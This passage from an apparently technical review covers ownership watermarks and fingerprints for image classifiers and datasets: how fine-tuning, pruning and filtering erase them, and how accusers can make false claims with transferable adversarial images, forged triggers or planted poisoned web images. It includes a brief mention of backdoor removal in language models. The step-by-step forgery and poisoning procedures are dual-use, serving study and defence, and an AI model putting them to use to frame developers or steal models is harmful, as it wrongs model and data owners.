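| Fashion-MNIST | 99.9% | 10.2% | 71.3% | 90.2% | 82.9% |
| UTKFace | 100% | 46.9% | 0% | 79.8% | 64.1% |

Fine-tuning erased the watermark on Fashion-MNIST, leaving the model with a score of about 10%, similar to that of an unmarked model. On UTKFace, scores after fine-tuning varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. Fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Pruning erased the watermark on UTKFace but left most of it on Fashion-MNIST, and it lowered accuracy a lot on both.

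The researchers count any result below that of an undefended watermark as a conflict, including the 71.3%. An owner could still make a good case for ownership with that result, since an unmarked model would score about 10%. Changing the patch size or marking up to 30% of the images didn't prevent the losses.

The watermark survived where the defence failed to remove the attacker's backdoor. After pruning, the backdoor still worked 66% of the time on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 9% on UTKFace. A different watermark, which the owner embeds by changing the training procedure, fits the same pattern. On UTKFace, this watermark remained at 99.7% after pruning, and the attack success rate was 99.6%.

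But these experiments couldn't have come out any other way, because Duddu and colleagues used the same white patch as both the watermark and the attack. The two percentages therefore measure nearly the same thing. The results confirm that a defence treats identical patches alike, but not whether it could remove an attacker's trigger while sparing a different one that belongs to the owner.

*BackFlush*, the paper on language models mentioned in the previous section, addresses this question. Its method trains a suspect model on harmless extra data and then makes it unlearn that data, which also removes older backdoors. Ordinary unlearning removed the owner's watermark too. A gentler version, which rotates the model's internal representations of words, reportedly cut the attack success rate to about 1% and kept the watermark.

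The method has no information about who planted each behaviour, so it can't use purpose to distinguish a watermark from an attack. The paper assumes a watermark that withstands fine-tuning and editing, and the gentler version of the method may remove fragile behaviour and leave robust behaviour in place. If so, a robust enough attack would also survive. Nobody appears to have shown the same result for image classifiers.

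Dataset watermarks fared much like model watermarks. After fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST, the ownership test failed in all five runs. On UTKFace, the average detection rate was 80%, with a standard deviation that suggests four complete successes and one complete failure.

Dataset inference still worked after fine-tuning or pruning. However, the owner ran it on a model they had fine-tuned or pruned themselves, so the test doesn't show whether a fingerprint taken earlier would survive a thief's changes.

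Owners can avoid much of the conflict by cleaning the model before they mark it. In one scheme that Duddu and colleagues tested, the owner's online service deliberately gives wrong answers to 0.2% of queries, and any imitation trained on the answers learns these errors. When the owner had already fine-tuned or pruned the model, imitations reproduced all of the planted errors on Fashion-MNIST and 70% to 73% on UTKFace. Imitations of an untreated UTKFace model reproduced 78%, a difference within the normal variation between runs. This mark doesn't help against someone who steals the model's files, because the errors aren't in the model. To protect against such theft, the owner can plant an ordinary trigger set in a last round of training after the clean-up.

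### Filtering the data before training

Duddu and colleagues left out defences that remove suspicious images before training, because the attacks by Koh and colleagues had shown that such filters aren't robust. Their experiments therefore provide no evidence about the detectors described earlier. There is little direct evidence on marked datasets, although researchers studying how to forge dataset marks have reported detection rates of over 99% for most marks.

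Results on ordinary poison suggest that many ownership marks would be easy to find. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, all five detectors found every BadNets image in CIFAR-10, and they should detect a BadNets dataset watermark in the same way.

The watermark of Li, Zhu and colleagues is even more conspicuous, because it marks 5,000 images. If the owner picks them evenly from the ten classes and gives them all one label, that class grows from 5,000 images to 9,500 and each of the others shrinks to 4,500, which anyone who counts the labels will notice. But some detectors might do worse here than on a small attack, because many assume that poisoned images are a minority of their class, and the marked images would be the majority.

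Marks with correct labels are harder to find, though perhaps only slightly. Bouaziz and colleagues make data taggants with gradient matching, and SAGE found nearly all images poisoned that way once it had two confirmed examples. A company that had identified two taggant images might be able to remove most of the rest. This is an inference, because the SAGE experiments didn't include ownership marks.

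Model owners can filter the data before adding the trigger set, but dataset owners can't. A company that trains on the data without permission may run a filter only to protect itself from attackers, but the filter will also destroy the evidence. A judge therefore can't treat a missing mark as a sign of innocence, or the use of a filter as a sign of guilt.

### Marks under deliberate removal

A thief has more freedom than an honest developer, because they can keep altering a stolen model for as long as it remains useful. Ngo and colleagues, whose work on restoring lost watermarks is described in the previous section, first measured how quickly fine-tuning removes watermarks. They tested five watermarking schemes, including that of Adi and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 with 200 trigger images. The images were noisy photographs, photographs with text on them, adversarial examples, or house numbers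 unrelated to the classes.

All five schemes lost watermark accuracy when the researchers fine-tuned the models on new images from the same ten classes. No scheme was consistently the best, but watermarks usually lasted longer when every trigger image had the same label than when the labels varied. The researchers suggest that a single label takes up less of the network's capacity.

That leaves the owner with a difficult choice, because the random labels that make the probability calculation reliable are also easier to erase.

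Ngo and colleagues suggest mixing some of the original training data into the fine-tuning when licensed customers want to adapt a model to their own images. In their ResNet models, this preserved the watermark much better when the trigger images were noisy or unrelated to the classes. It didn't help in vision transformers, where the watermark sometimes faded even faster.

Retraining on the original data can bring back a watermark after fine-tuning, but it failed when the thief had trained an imitation instead. The researchers' explanation is that an imitation starts from different parameters, so retraining has no earlier state to return to. Some watermarks did carry over to imitations. One scheme designed for that purpose kept 65% to 69% of its matches with three of the four kinds of trigger image.

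*Evading Data Provenance* argues that earlier researchers overestimated the durability of marks on datasets because they tried only weak methods of removal. In one comparison, heavier image augmentation, limits on weight size and softened labels all failed to hide any of four marks and fingerprints. Some p-values were around 0.007, just below the paper's detection threshold of 0.01.

The paper's own method trains a replacement network that learns the classes but not the peculiarities of the marked dataset. It evaded all eleven ownership tests the researchers tried, including BadNets, radioactive data, the domain watermark and dataset inference. A mark on a public dataset is therefore likely to expose careless users but not determined ones.

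### Marks that licensed users can recognise

Dataset owners can also tell people they trust which images they planted. The keyed signal of Zhu and colleagues, described in the first section, lets owners do this for deliberately poisoned images. A licensed user with the key could keep the declared images, or remove their poison, and still run a filter for undeclared poison.

The key is a list of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value it covers. The owner slightly raises the pixel values where the key has +1 and lowers them where it has −1. When the user multiplies each pixel value by its key entry and adds up the results, every one of these changes increases the total, while the ordinary contents of the picture mostly cancel out because the signs are random.

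If the signal changes q pixel values by ε each, on a scale from 0 to 1, it adds qε to the total. The signal is reliable only if qε exceeds the random variation in the totals of unmarked images.

Zhu and colleagues work out how long the signal must be in two situations. If a third party adds it to images that somebody has already poisoned, the key covers all d pixel values in the image, and the random variation grows with √d. The required length is

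q > (2/ε) × √(2d ln(1/ω)).

If the poisoner adds the signal, they can reserve some pixel values for it and put the poison in the others. The variation then grows only with √q, and the required length is

q > 9 ln(1/ω) / (2ε²).

In both formulas, ω is the acceptable error rate. For a large dataset, the third party's signal will very probably work on at least a fraction 1 − 2ω of the images, and the poisoner's on at least 1 − ω.

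A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, so d = 3,072. With changes of 16 out of 255, ε is about 0.063. For ω = 0.05, the third party needs

(2/0.0627) × √(2 × 3,072 × 3.00) ≈ 4,300 values,

and the poisoner needs

9 × 3.00 / (2 × 0.0627²) ≈ 3,400 values.

The image has only 3,072 values, so neither guarantee applies. If the poisoner accepts ω = 0.07, the requirement falls to about 3,040 values, which leaves about 32 for the poison.

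The guarantees are more useful for larger pictures. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The third party would need about 30,000 of them, or 20%, and the poisoner would still need only 3,400, or 2%.

The signal must also leave the poison working, or an ownership test that depends on the poison would fail. In Zhu and colleagues' theory, when the poisoner adds the signal, the upper limit on q is roughly √d divided by the size of the poison's pixel changes, up to an unknown constant. Ignoring the constant, the limit is about 880 for a CIFAR-10 image and 6,200 for the larger photograph. Only the photograph can carry a signal that meets both conditions.

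In practice, much shorter signals work. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with Narcissus as the poisoning attack, although *Evading Data Provenance* treats it as an ownership mark. A detection score of 1 means that the key separates marked from unmarked images perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than guessing. Without any signal, the attack success rate was 95.0%.

| Values carrying the signal | Third party: detection score | Third party: attack success | Poisoner: detection score | Poisoner: attack success |
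|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.552 | 93.0% | 0.929 | 91.3% |
| 500 | 0.951 | 93.1% | 0.997 | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 92.4% | 0.999 | 92.0% |
| 2,000 | 1.000 | 90.4% | 1.000 | 22.5% |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 90.0% | 1.000 | 9.8% |

A poisoner who adds the signal should use about 500 to 1,000 values, since longer signals leave too little room for the poison. A third party can safely use more because it adds its signal on top of the poison, but this increases the total change to each pixel. The theory explains why detection improves with signal length, but its guarantees are far too cautious for images of this size.

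Without the right key, detection is close to guessing, so the signal doesn't help an unlicensed user find the marked images. Processing that removes faint patterns can hide the signal even from someone who has the key, but in the experiments it also removed most or all of the poison's effect. The dataset owner still loses the ownership mark along with the signal.

The scheme also depends on keeping the key secret. Anyone who obtained it could add the signal to their own harmful images and pass them off as approved. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest giving each image its own authentication code, which the owner computes from the finished image with a second secret key. A forger with only the first key can imitate the signal but can't produce a valid code.

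## Can an ownership test accuse the wrong party?

A judge can use the binomial formula to calculate how often a given number of matches would occur by chance, but wrong verdicts have other causes too. An accuser can register images that fool many models, and a guilty party can forge a rival mark. Even when everyone is honest, some tests mistake similar models for copies, and a developer may have trained on marked images without knowing it.

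### Images that fool many models

A timestamped commitment stops an accuser from tailoring the evidence to a model that already exists. Liu and colleagues found that a dishonest accuser doesn't need to. Adversarial examples often transfer, which means that an image altered to fool one network also tends to fool other networks trained for the same task. The accuser can therefore prepare the evidence years in advance:

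1. Collect images similar to those that rivals are likely to use, and train a model to present as the original.
2. Train several more models on similar images. The researchers used ten for CIFAR-10, eight for ImageNet and two for photographs of faces.
3. Take 100 images and alter each one, by at most 16 out of 255 per pixel, so that all of these models tend to get it wrong.
4. Commit to the first model, the altered images and the wrong labels, and get a timestamp.
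5. Wait for a rival to release a model, then ask the judge to run the test.

In the third step, the program looks for the altered image x that maximises

L(F₀(x), y) + (1/n) Σ L(Fᵢ(x), y), for i = 1 to n,

where F₀ is the model that the accuser will present, F₁ to Fₙ are the extra models, and y is the true label. Some schemes fix the wrong label in advance. For those, the program minimises the same sum with that label in place of y.

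The timestamp is genuine, but it only shows when the accuser chose the images, not how.

The researchers attacked six schemes. They assumed that a judge would normally set the threshold at the average score of independent models and copies. They also tried a stricter threshold, the lowest score of any copy. In the table, the accuser and the suspect used different network designs and training images. The figures are percentages of matching labels, except those for dataset inference, which are a rescaled measure of the difference between private and public images.

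| Scheme | Usual threshold, CIFAR-10 | Strict threshold, CIFAR-10 | False claim, CIFAR-10 | Usual threshold, Amazon Rekognition | False claim, Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures with random labels | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 | 42.4 | 68.4 |
| Entangled watermark | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 2.9 | 68.0 |
| Blind watermark (ordinary-looking trigger images) | 61.5 | 100 | 94.3 | 55.5 | 68.4 |
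| DAWN (deliberate wrong answers to some queries) | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 26.0 | 68.0 |
| Fingerprint made of adversarial examples | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 | 28.5 | 68.4 |
| Dataset inference | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100 | 14.1 | 99.9 |

Every false claim passed the usual threshold. On CIFAR-10, false claims under the blind watermark and DAWN failed the strict threshold of 100%, although the paper's text mentions only the blind watermark. That threshold isn't much use to an honest owner, because a thief could escape by changing a single answer.

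The Rekognition result is less striking than the others because the task had only two labels. Choosing labels at random would give 50 matches on average, and 68 or more about once in 5,000 attempts. But an accurate classifier should rarely choose the wrong label, so the altered images had a large effect on Amazon's model.

The attack takes little compute. Making the images took 9 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor, and each extra CIFAR-10 model took 18 minutes to train. The accuser's model can be less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser with a 75% accurate model could claim ownership of one with 86% accuracy. The accuser mainly needs training data similar to the suspect's, and this requirement may protect models trained on rare or private images.

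Without a timestamp, the accuser can query the suspect model directly and alter the images until that model gives the chosen answers. According to the paper, no model was known to have a timestamp at the time of publication.

Some fingerprints compare two models' full outputs instead of looking for shared mistakes. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attacked these by altering images to make the correct answer more obvious, so that any competent model would give nearly the same confident output. On photographs of dogs, this reduced the distance between the accuser's model and independent models, as measured by a method called ModelDiff, from 0.131 to 0.093. That is below the average distance for genuine copies, which was 0.108.

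The researchers conclude that all three methods they attacked are vulnerable, but the evidence is weaker for two of them, Zest and SAC. After the attack, Zest still placed independent models 20% to 36% further from the original model than the average copy. SAC barely distinguished copies from independent models even before the attack.

### A rival mark forged after the accusation

An accused developer who did train on a marked dataset can try to confuse the judge by presenting a second trigger as their own mark. *Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make one that works about as well as the owner's, which leaves the judge with similar evidence from both sides.

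1. Find the marked images in the published dataset with a frequency detector, and query the accused model to find the target class.
2. Train a clean model on the remaining images.
3. Train a small network to turn random noise into a new trigger. On the accused model, the new trigger should produce the same answers as the owner's. On the clean model, it should have as little effect as the owner's.
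4. Run the owner's statistical test with the new trigger.

The researchers tried this on six kinds of backdoor mark, with 10% of the images marked. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19 separately on CIFAR-10 and on 100,000 images from ImageNet. The forged triggers worked on 87% to 100% of test images, and the originals on 81% to 100%.

For marks that the owner had pasted or faintly blended into images, the t-test gave p-values of 10⁻²⁴ or less for the forged triggers and 10⁻¹⁷ or less for the originals. Some forgeries gave weaker evidence than the marks they imitated, for example about 10⁻⁷⁵ against 10⁻⁹², but both values are so small that the difference would not matter to a judge. Neither the original nor the forged triggers had a significant effect on models trained without marked images.

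For most of the marks, the marked images were easy to find. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was at least 99% for five marks and 90.2% for BadNets. If accuracy means the share of all training images sorted correctly, the BadNets result is barely better than flagging no images, which would score 90%. The forgery still worked against BadNets. Li and colleagues expect the forgery's quality to suffer if detection accuracy falls below about 80%.

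The paper also presents a theorem that any ownership test based only on a model's behaviour is open to forgery. It calls two triggers t₁ and t₂ equivalent if, for every image x,

P(the model puts x with t₁ in the target class) = P(the model puts x with t₂ in the target class).

The theorem then states that a test can't distinguish equivalent triggers. This is true almost by definition, because a test that uses only the model's answers must give the same result when the answers are the same. The theorem doesn't show that an equivalent trigger exists or that anyone can find it, so the case for the attack rests on the experiments. The proof's conclusion that the two p-values are equal is also slightly too strong. At most, they have the same distribution, and in the experiments they often differed by many orders of magnitude.

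The researchers say that a timestamp counters this attack well. The owner can register a hash of the trigger before releasing the dataset. The forger needs the published dataset and a model trained on it, so their trigger will have a later date. Even without a registered hash, a dated copy of the dataset would probably help the owner, because it contains thousands of images with the original trigger and none with the forged one.

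### Similar models that nobody copied

Dataset inference can accuse an honest developer even when no one cheats. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* describes a test in which researchers split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at random into two halves. The owner trained on one half, and an independent developer trained on the other. The researchers did the same with CIFAR-100, and ran the black-box version of dataset inference with ten private images. The p-values are averages over five runs.

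| Suspect model | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own model | 87% | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Independent model, trained on the other half | 87% | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² |
| Independent model, trained on the public comparison images | 64% | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The original study of dataset inference used only the last kind of independent model. That made the method look safer than it is, because the owner had used the same public images to train the network that scores the suspect model.

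Part of the problem is chance. For the simple linear classifier that the method's inventors analysed, the researchers calculate the probability of a false alarm as

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m))),

where k is the number of private images the owner reveals, m is the number of training images, D is the number of pure noise values in each image, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 50,000 and D = 10, the probability is 49% for ten images and 31% for 10,000. Even if the owner revealed all 50,000, it would still be 13%. A larger D would reduce the risk, but when the useful signal is weak, it also makes the classifier inaccurate. In the researchers' setting, accuracy can reach 99.9% with D = 10 but at most 62% with D = 1,000.

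Chance can't fully explain the false accusation, though. Chance errors should fade as the owner reveals more images, but with the real networks, the accusation grew stronger as the number rose from 10 to 100. The researchers trained the scoring network on more data, including some of the independent developer's images, and then tried a larger scoring network. The independent model still got p-values of 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁷.

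This result is puzzling because the independent model was trained on neither the owner's private images nor the public ones, so both groups should score alike. The researchers argue that two networks trained on similar data have similar margins. That would explain why the networks are hard to tell apart, but not why private and public images score differently on the independent one. Perhaps CIFAR-10's training and test pictures differ slightly, or the scoring network has learned something other than membership in the training set.

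If a difference between the two groups of images causes the false accusations, the owner could avoid them by using a random held-out part of their private data for comparison instead of public images. For an independent model, the two groups would then be interchangeable, so a significant difference could arise only by chance. This inference would need testing.

In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in models fine-tuned from a pretrained network. They also split CIFAR-10 in half, then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on one half and a VGG-16 on the other. Dataset inference flagged each model as a copy of the other, with p-values of 10⁻⁴⁸ and 10⁻²⁸. It also flagged a VGG-16 that was fine-tuned on a noisy version of its half and was only 63.5% accurate.

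In a further test on ImageNet, the suspect was an independent model fine-tuned on 200 other classes. Dataset inference gave it a p-value of 10⁻⁸, the same as for an exact copy.

Zhu and colleagues propose a replacement that uses a poisoned model as a measuring tool:

1. Choose the 10% of training images on which the owner's model has the lowest loss. Add a BadNets trigger to them, change their labels, and fine-tune a copy of the owner's model on the result. This second model keeps the general skill but loses much of what the first had learned about those particular images.
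2. Fine-tune a third model from the same pretrained network, leaving out the half of the training images that the owner's model learned best.
3. Subtract the poisoned model's outputs from those of the owner's model, and also from those of the third model. Train a small classifier to tell the two sets of differences apart.
4. Subtract the poisoned model's outputs from the suspect's, and use a t-test to check whether the classifier usually attributes the differences to the owner.

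The subtraction is meant to remove what any good model would learn. The owner's released model stays unchanged, so licensed users don't get a backdoor. The new method detected copies made in six ways on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with p-values of about 10⁻⁴ or less, and cleared the independent models with p-values of 0.20 and 0.99. When the researchers left out either of the two extra models, the method wrongly identified the independent model as a copy.

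Those results are encouraging, but they come from very few independent models. In the main tests, the independent developer had trained on a different image collection or on other ImageNet classes. Training the independent model on the other half of the owner's dataset would have been a harder test, and dataset inference failed that test.

False accusations of this kind could easily happen in practice. Two companies may buy data from the same vendor or photograph the same kind of product, and neither can prove that its data is unlike anyone else's.

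Dataset inference can also miss a real theft. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* reports that when a thief adversarially trained a model on the owner's data, the test gave p-values of 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100. The adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy by 6 and 13 percentage points, respectively. Dataset inference probably survived adversarial training in the previous section's experiments because the owner's model had been adversarially trained too.

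### Marks that a developer picks up by accident

Suppose a developer trains a classifier from scratch on pictures from the web, some of which carry another company's mark. A test for the mark will correctly show that the marked pictures influenced the model, but not that the developer knew about them or meant to use them.

A dataset owner may still have a fair complaint about unlicensed use, but an accusation of model theft is false if the images belong to a model watermark.

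An accuser could set this up deliberately by planting a trigger set in their own model, registering it, and then posting the same images where rivals collect training data. This would be an ordinary poisoning attack with a different purpose, so the earlier experiments give some idea of how difficult it would be. Liu and colleagues' attack works differently, because their accuser has no influence over the suspect's training.

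A few hundred images with a shared trigger and changed labels could be enough for an accuser to make a developer's model falsely pass an ownership test. Unrelated pictures with random labels would be harder to plant, because a network needs many repetitions to memorise them. The accuser would have to post many copies, and a developer who removes duplicates might delete them. If the developer assigns the labels, the accuser would also need a clean-label method.

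The usual safeguards don't help against framing. The accuser's timestamp is early and genuine. The trigger labels may be random, but the suspect model has learned them, so its predictions aren't independent of them and the binomial formula gives a tiny p-value. Independent models trained on clean data won't reproduce the trigger labels, which makes the accusation look even stronger.

The developer's best defence is probably a record of the training data. If the trigger images are in it, the judge can retrain the classifier without them and see whether the mark disappears. A thief could add trigger images to the record later, so the developer should file a hash of the dataset before any dispute.

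Records of the training process are less reliable. In proof-of-learning, a developer saves intermediate versions of the model so that a judge can repeat the training. Liu and colleagues point out that other researchers have produced valid-looking records with less work than the original training took.

### What each remedy blocks

The table summarises what the main remedies could do. Several entries are inferences from how the attacks work, and the conditions matter.

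| Remedy | Images that fool many models | Rival mark forged later | Similar independent models | Accidental use of marked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp before release | No | Yes | No | No |
| Judge tests the evidence on independent models | Yes, with a timestamp | No | Yes, if their training data is similar enough | No |
| Judge chooses the trigger images, or draws the labels after the images are fixed | Yes | Yes, if the judge keeps dated records | Yes, for watermarks | No |
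| Targeted fingerprint | In the tests so far | Yes, with a timestamp | In the tests so far | Yes, because the owner plants nothing |
| Dated record of the suspect's training data | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

A judge can check the evidence by testing it on independent models, because transferable images fool those models too. If the test flags all of them as stolen, the judge can throw out the claim. An accuser might query the judge's models and make images that don't fool them. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest making each dispute expensive to start, which would hardly affect honest owners because they rarely need to start one. The judge also needs suitable data to train the independent models, which may be hard to get for something like medical scans.

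Alternatively, the judge can generate the trigger set. For watermarks, the judge has to do this before training, so owners would have to involve the judge for every model they release. For fingerprints, the judge can wait until there is a dispute. This remedy doesn't work for DAWN, where customers' queries supply the images, or for dataset inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand.

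It may be enough for the judge to draw only the labels. If the accuser commits to the images first and the judge then assigns random labels, the binomial formula holds however strange the images are. This order matters because an accuser who already knows the labels can alter the images to fit them. The judge should also limit the number of registrations, because an accuser with 1,000 registered trigger sets can expect one of them to give a p-value below 0.001 by chance.

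A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the procedure doesn't solve the problem. For a watermark, the proof can't cover how the accuser chose the images. For a fingerprint, it would have to cover the whole training run, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

The suspect can also protect their own model through adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points and made training take 3 to 30 times as long. The false claim might still have succeeded, because 32.5% is above the usual threshold of 29% for abstract pictures with random labels.

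Shao and colleagues try to make false claims harder with targeted fingerprints. The owner registers a pattern of 256 bits, such as a small black-and-white logo, together with the model and a set of test images. In one version, each test image supplies one bit:

1. Start with an ordinary image and alter it slightly.
2. Compare the model's outputs for the original and the altered image, using the cosine of the angle between them.
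3. Record a 1 if the cosine is at least 0.924, and a −1 otherwise.
4. Adjust the alterations until the bits spell out the registered pattern, both on the owner's model and on several modified copies of it.

The test flags a suspect model as reused if it gets no more than 80 of the 256 bits wrong. If each bit were decided by a coin toss, that would happen less than once in a billion times. In the experiments, both versions of the method detected all 48 reused models and raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models. On the same comparisons, five older black-box fingerprints had false-alarm rates of 4% to 40%.

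The researchers also tried to make transferable fingerprints by optimising the images on independent models as well, but the test still cleared other independent models. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the test resists false claims, and the coin-toss calculation doesn't apply to images that an accuser has optimised.

A simpler attack, which requires no training, also seems possible. If the accuser doesn't alter an image, the two outputs are identical and every model gives a 1, so an accuser who registers a pattern with at least 176 ones could claim any model. A logo on a plain background might have that many. The registry should draw the pattern at random, or at least require a balance of ones and minus ones. To match the minus ones, the accuser would still need alterations that change many models' outputs, as transferable adversarial examples do.

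The method is less certain when the suspect model returns only labels. In that setting, independent models got 37% of the bits wrong on average, rather than the 50% expected by chance. If each bit independently had a 37% chance of being wrong, the test would wrongly flag about 3% to 4% of independent models, although it flagged none in the experiment.

Most of these remedies need an institution to keep the records and run the tests. Shao and colleagues note that no suitable registry exists yet and that there are no mature legal provisions for this kind of verification. They suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could take on the job.

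The Beijing court in the Douyin case compared the two models directly instead of relying on planted test images. Comparing model files avoids most of the errors described here, because two networks trained separately from random starting points don't end up with nearly the same parameters. But an accuser may need black-box evidence to persuade a court to order access to the files.
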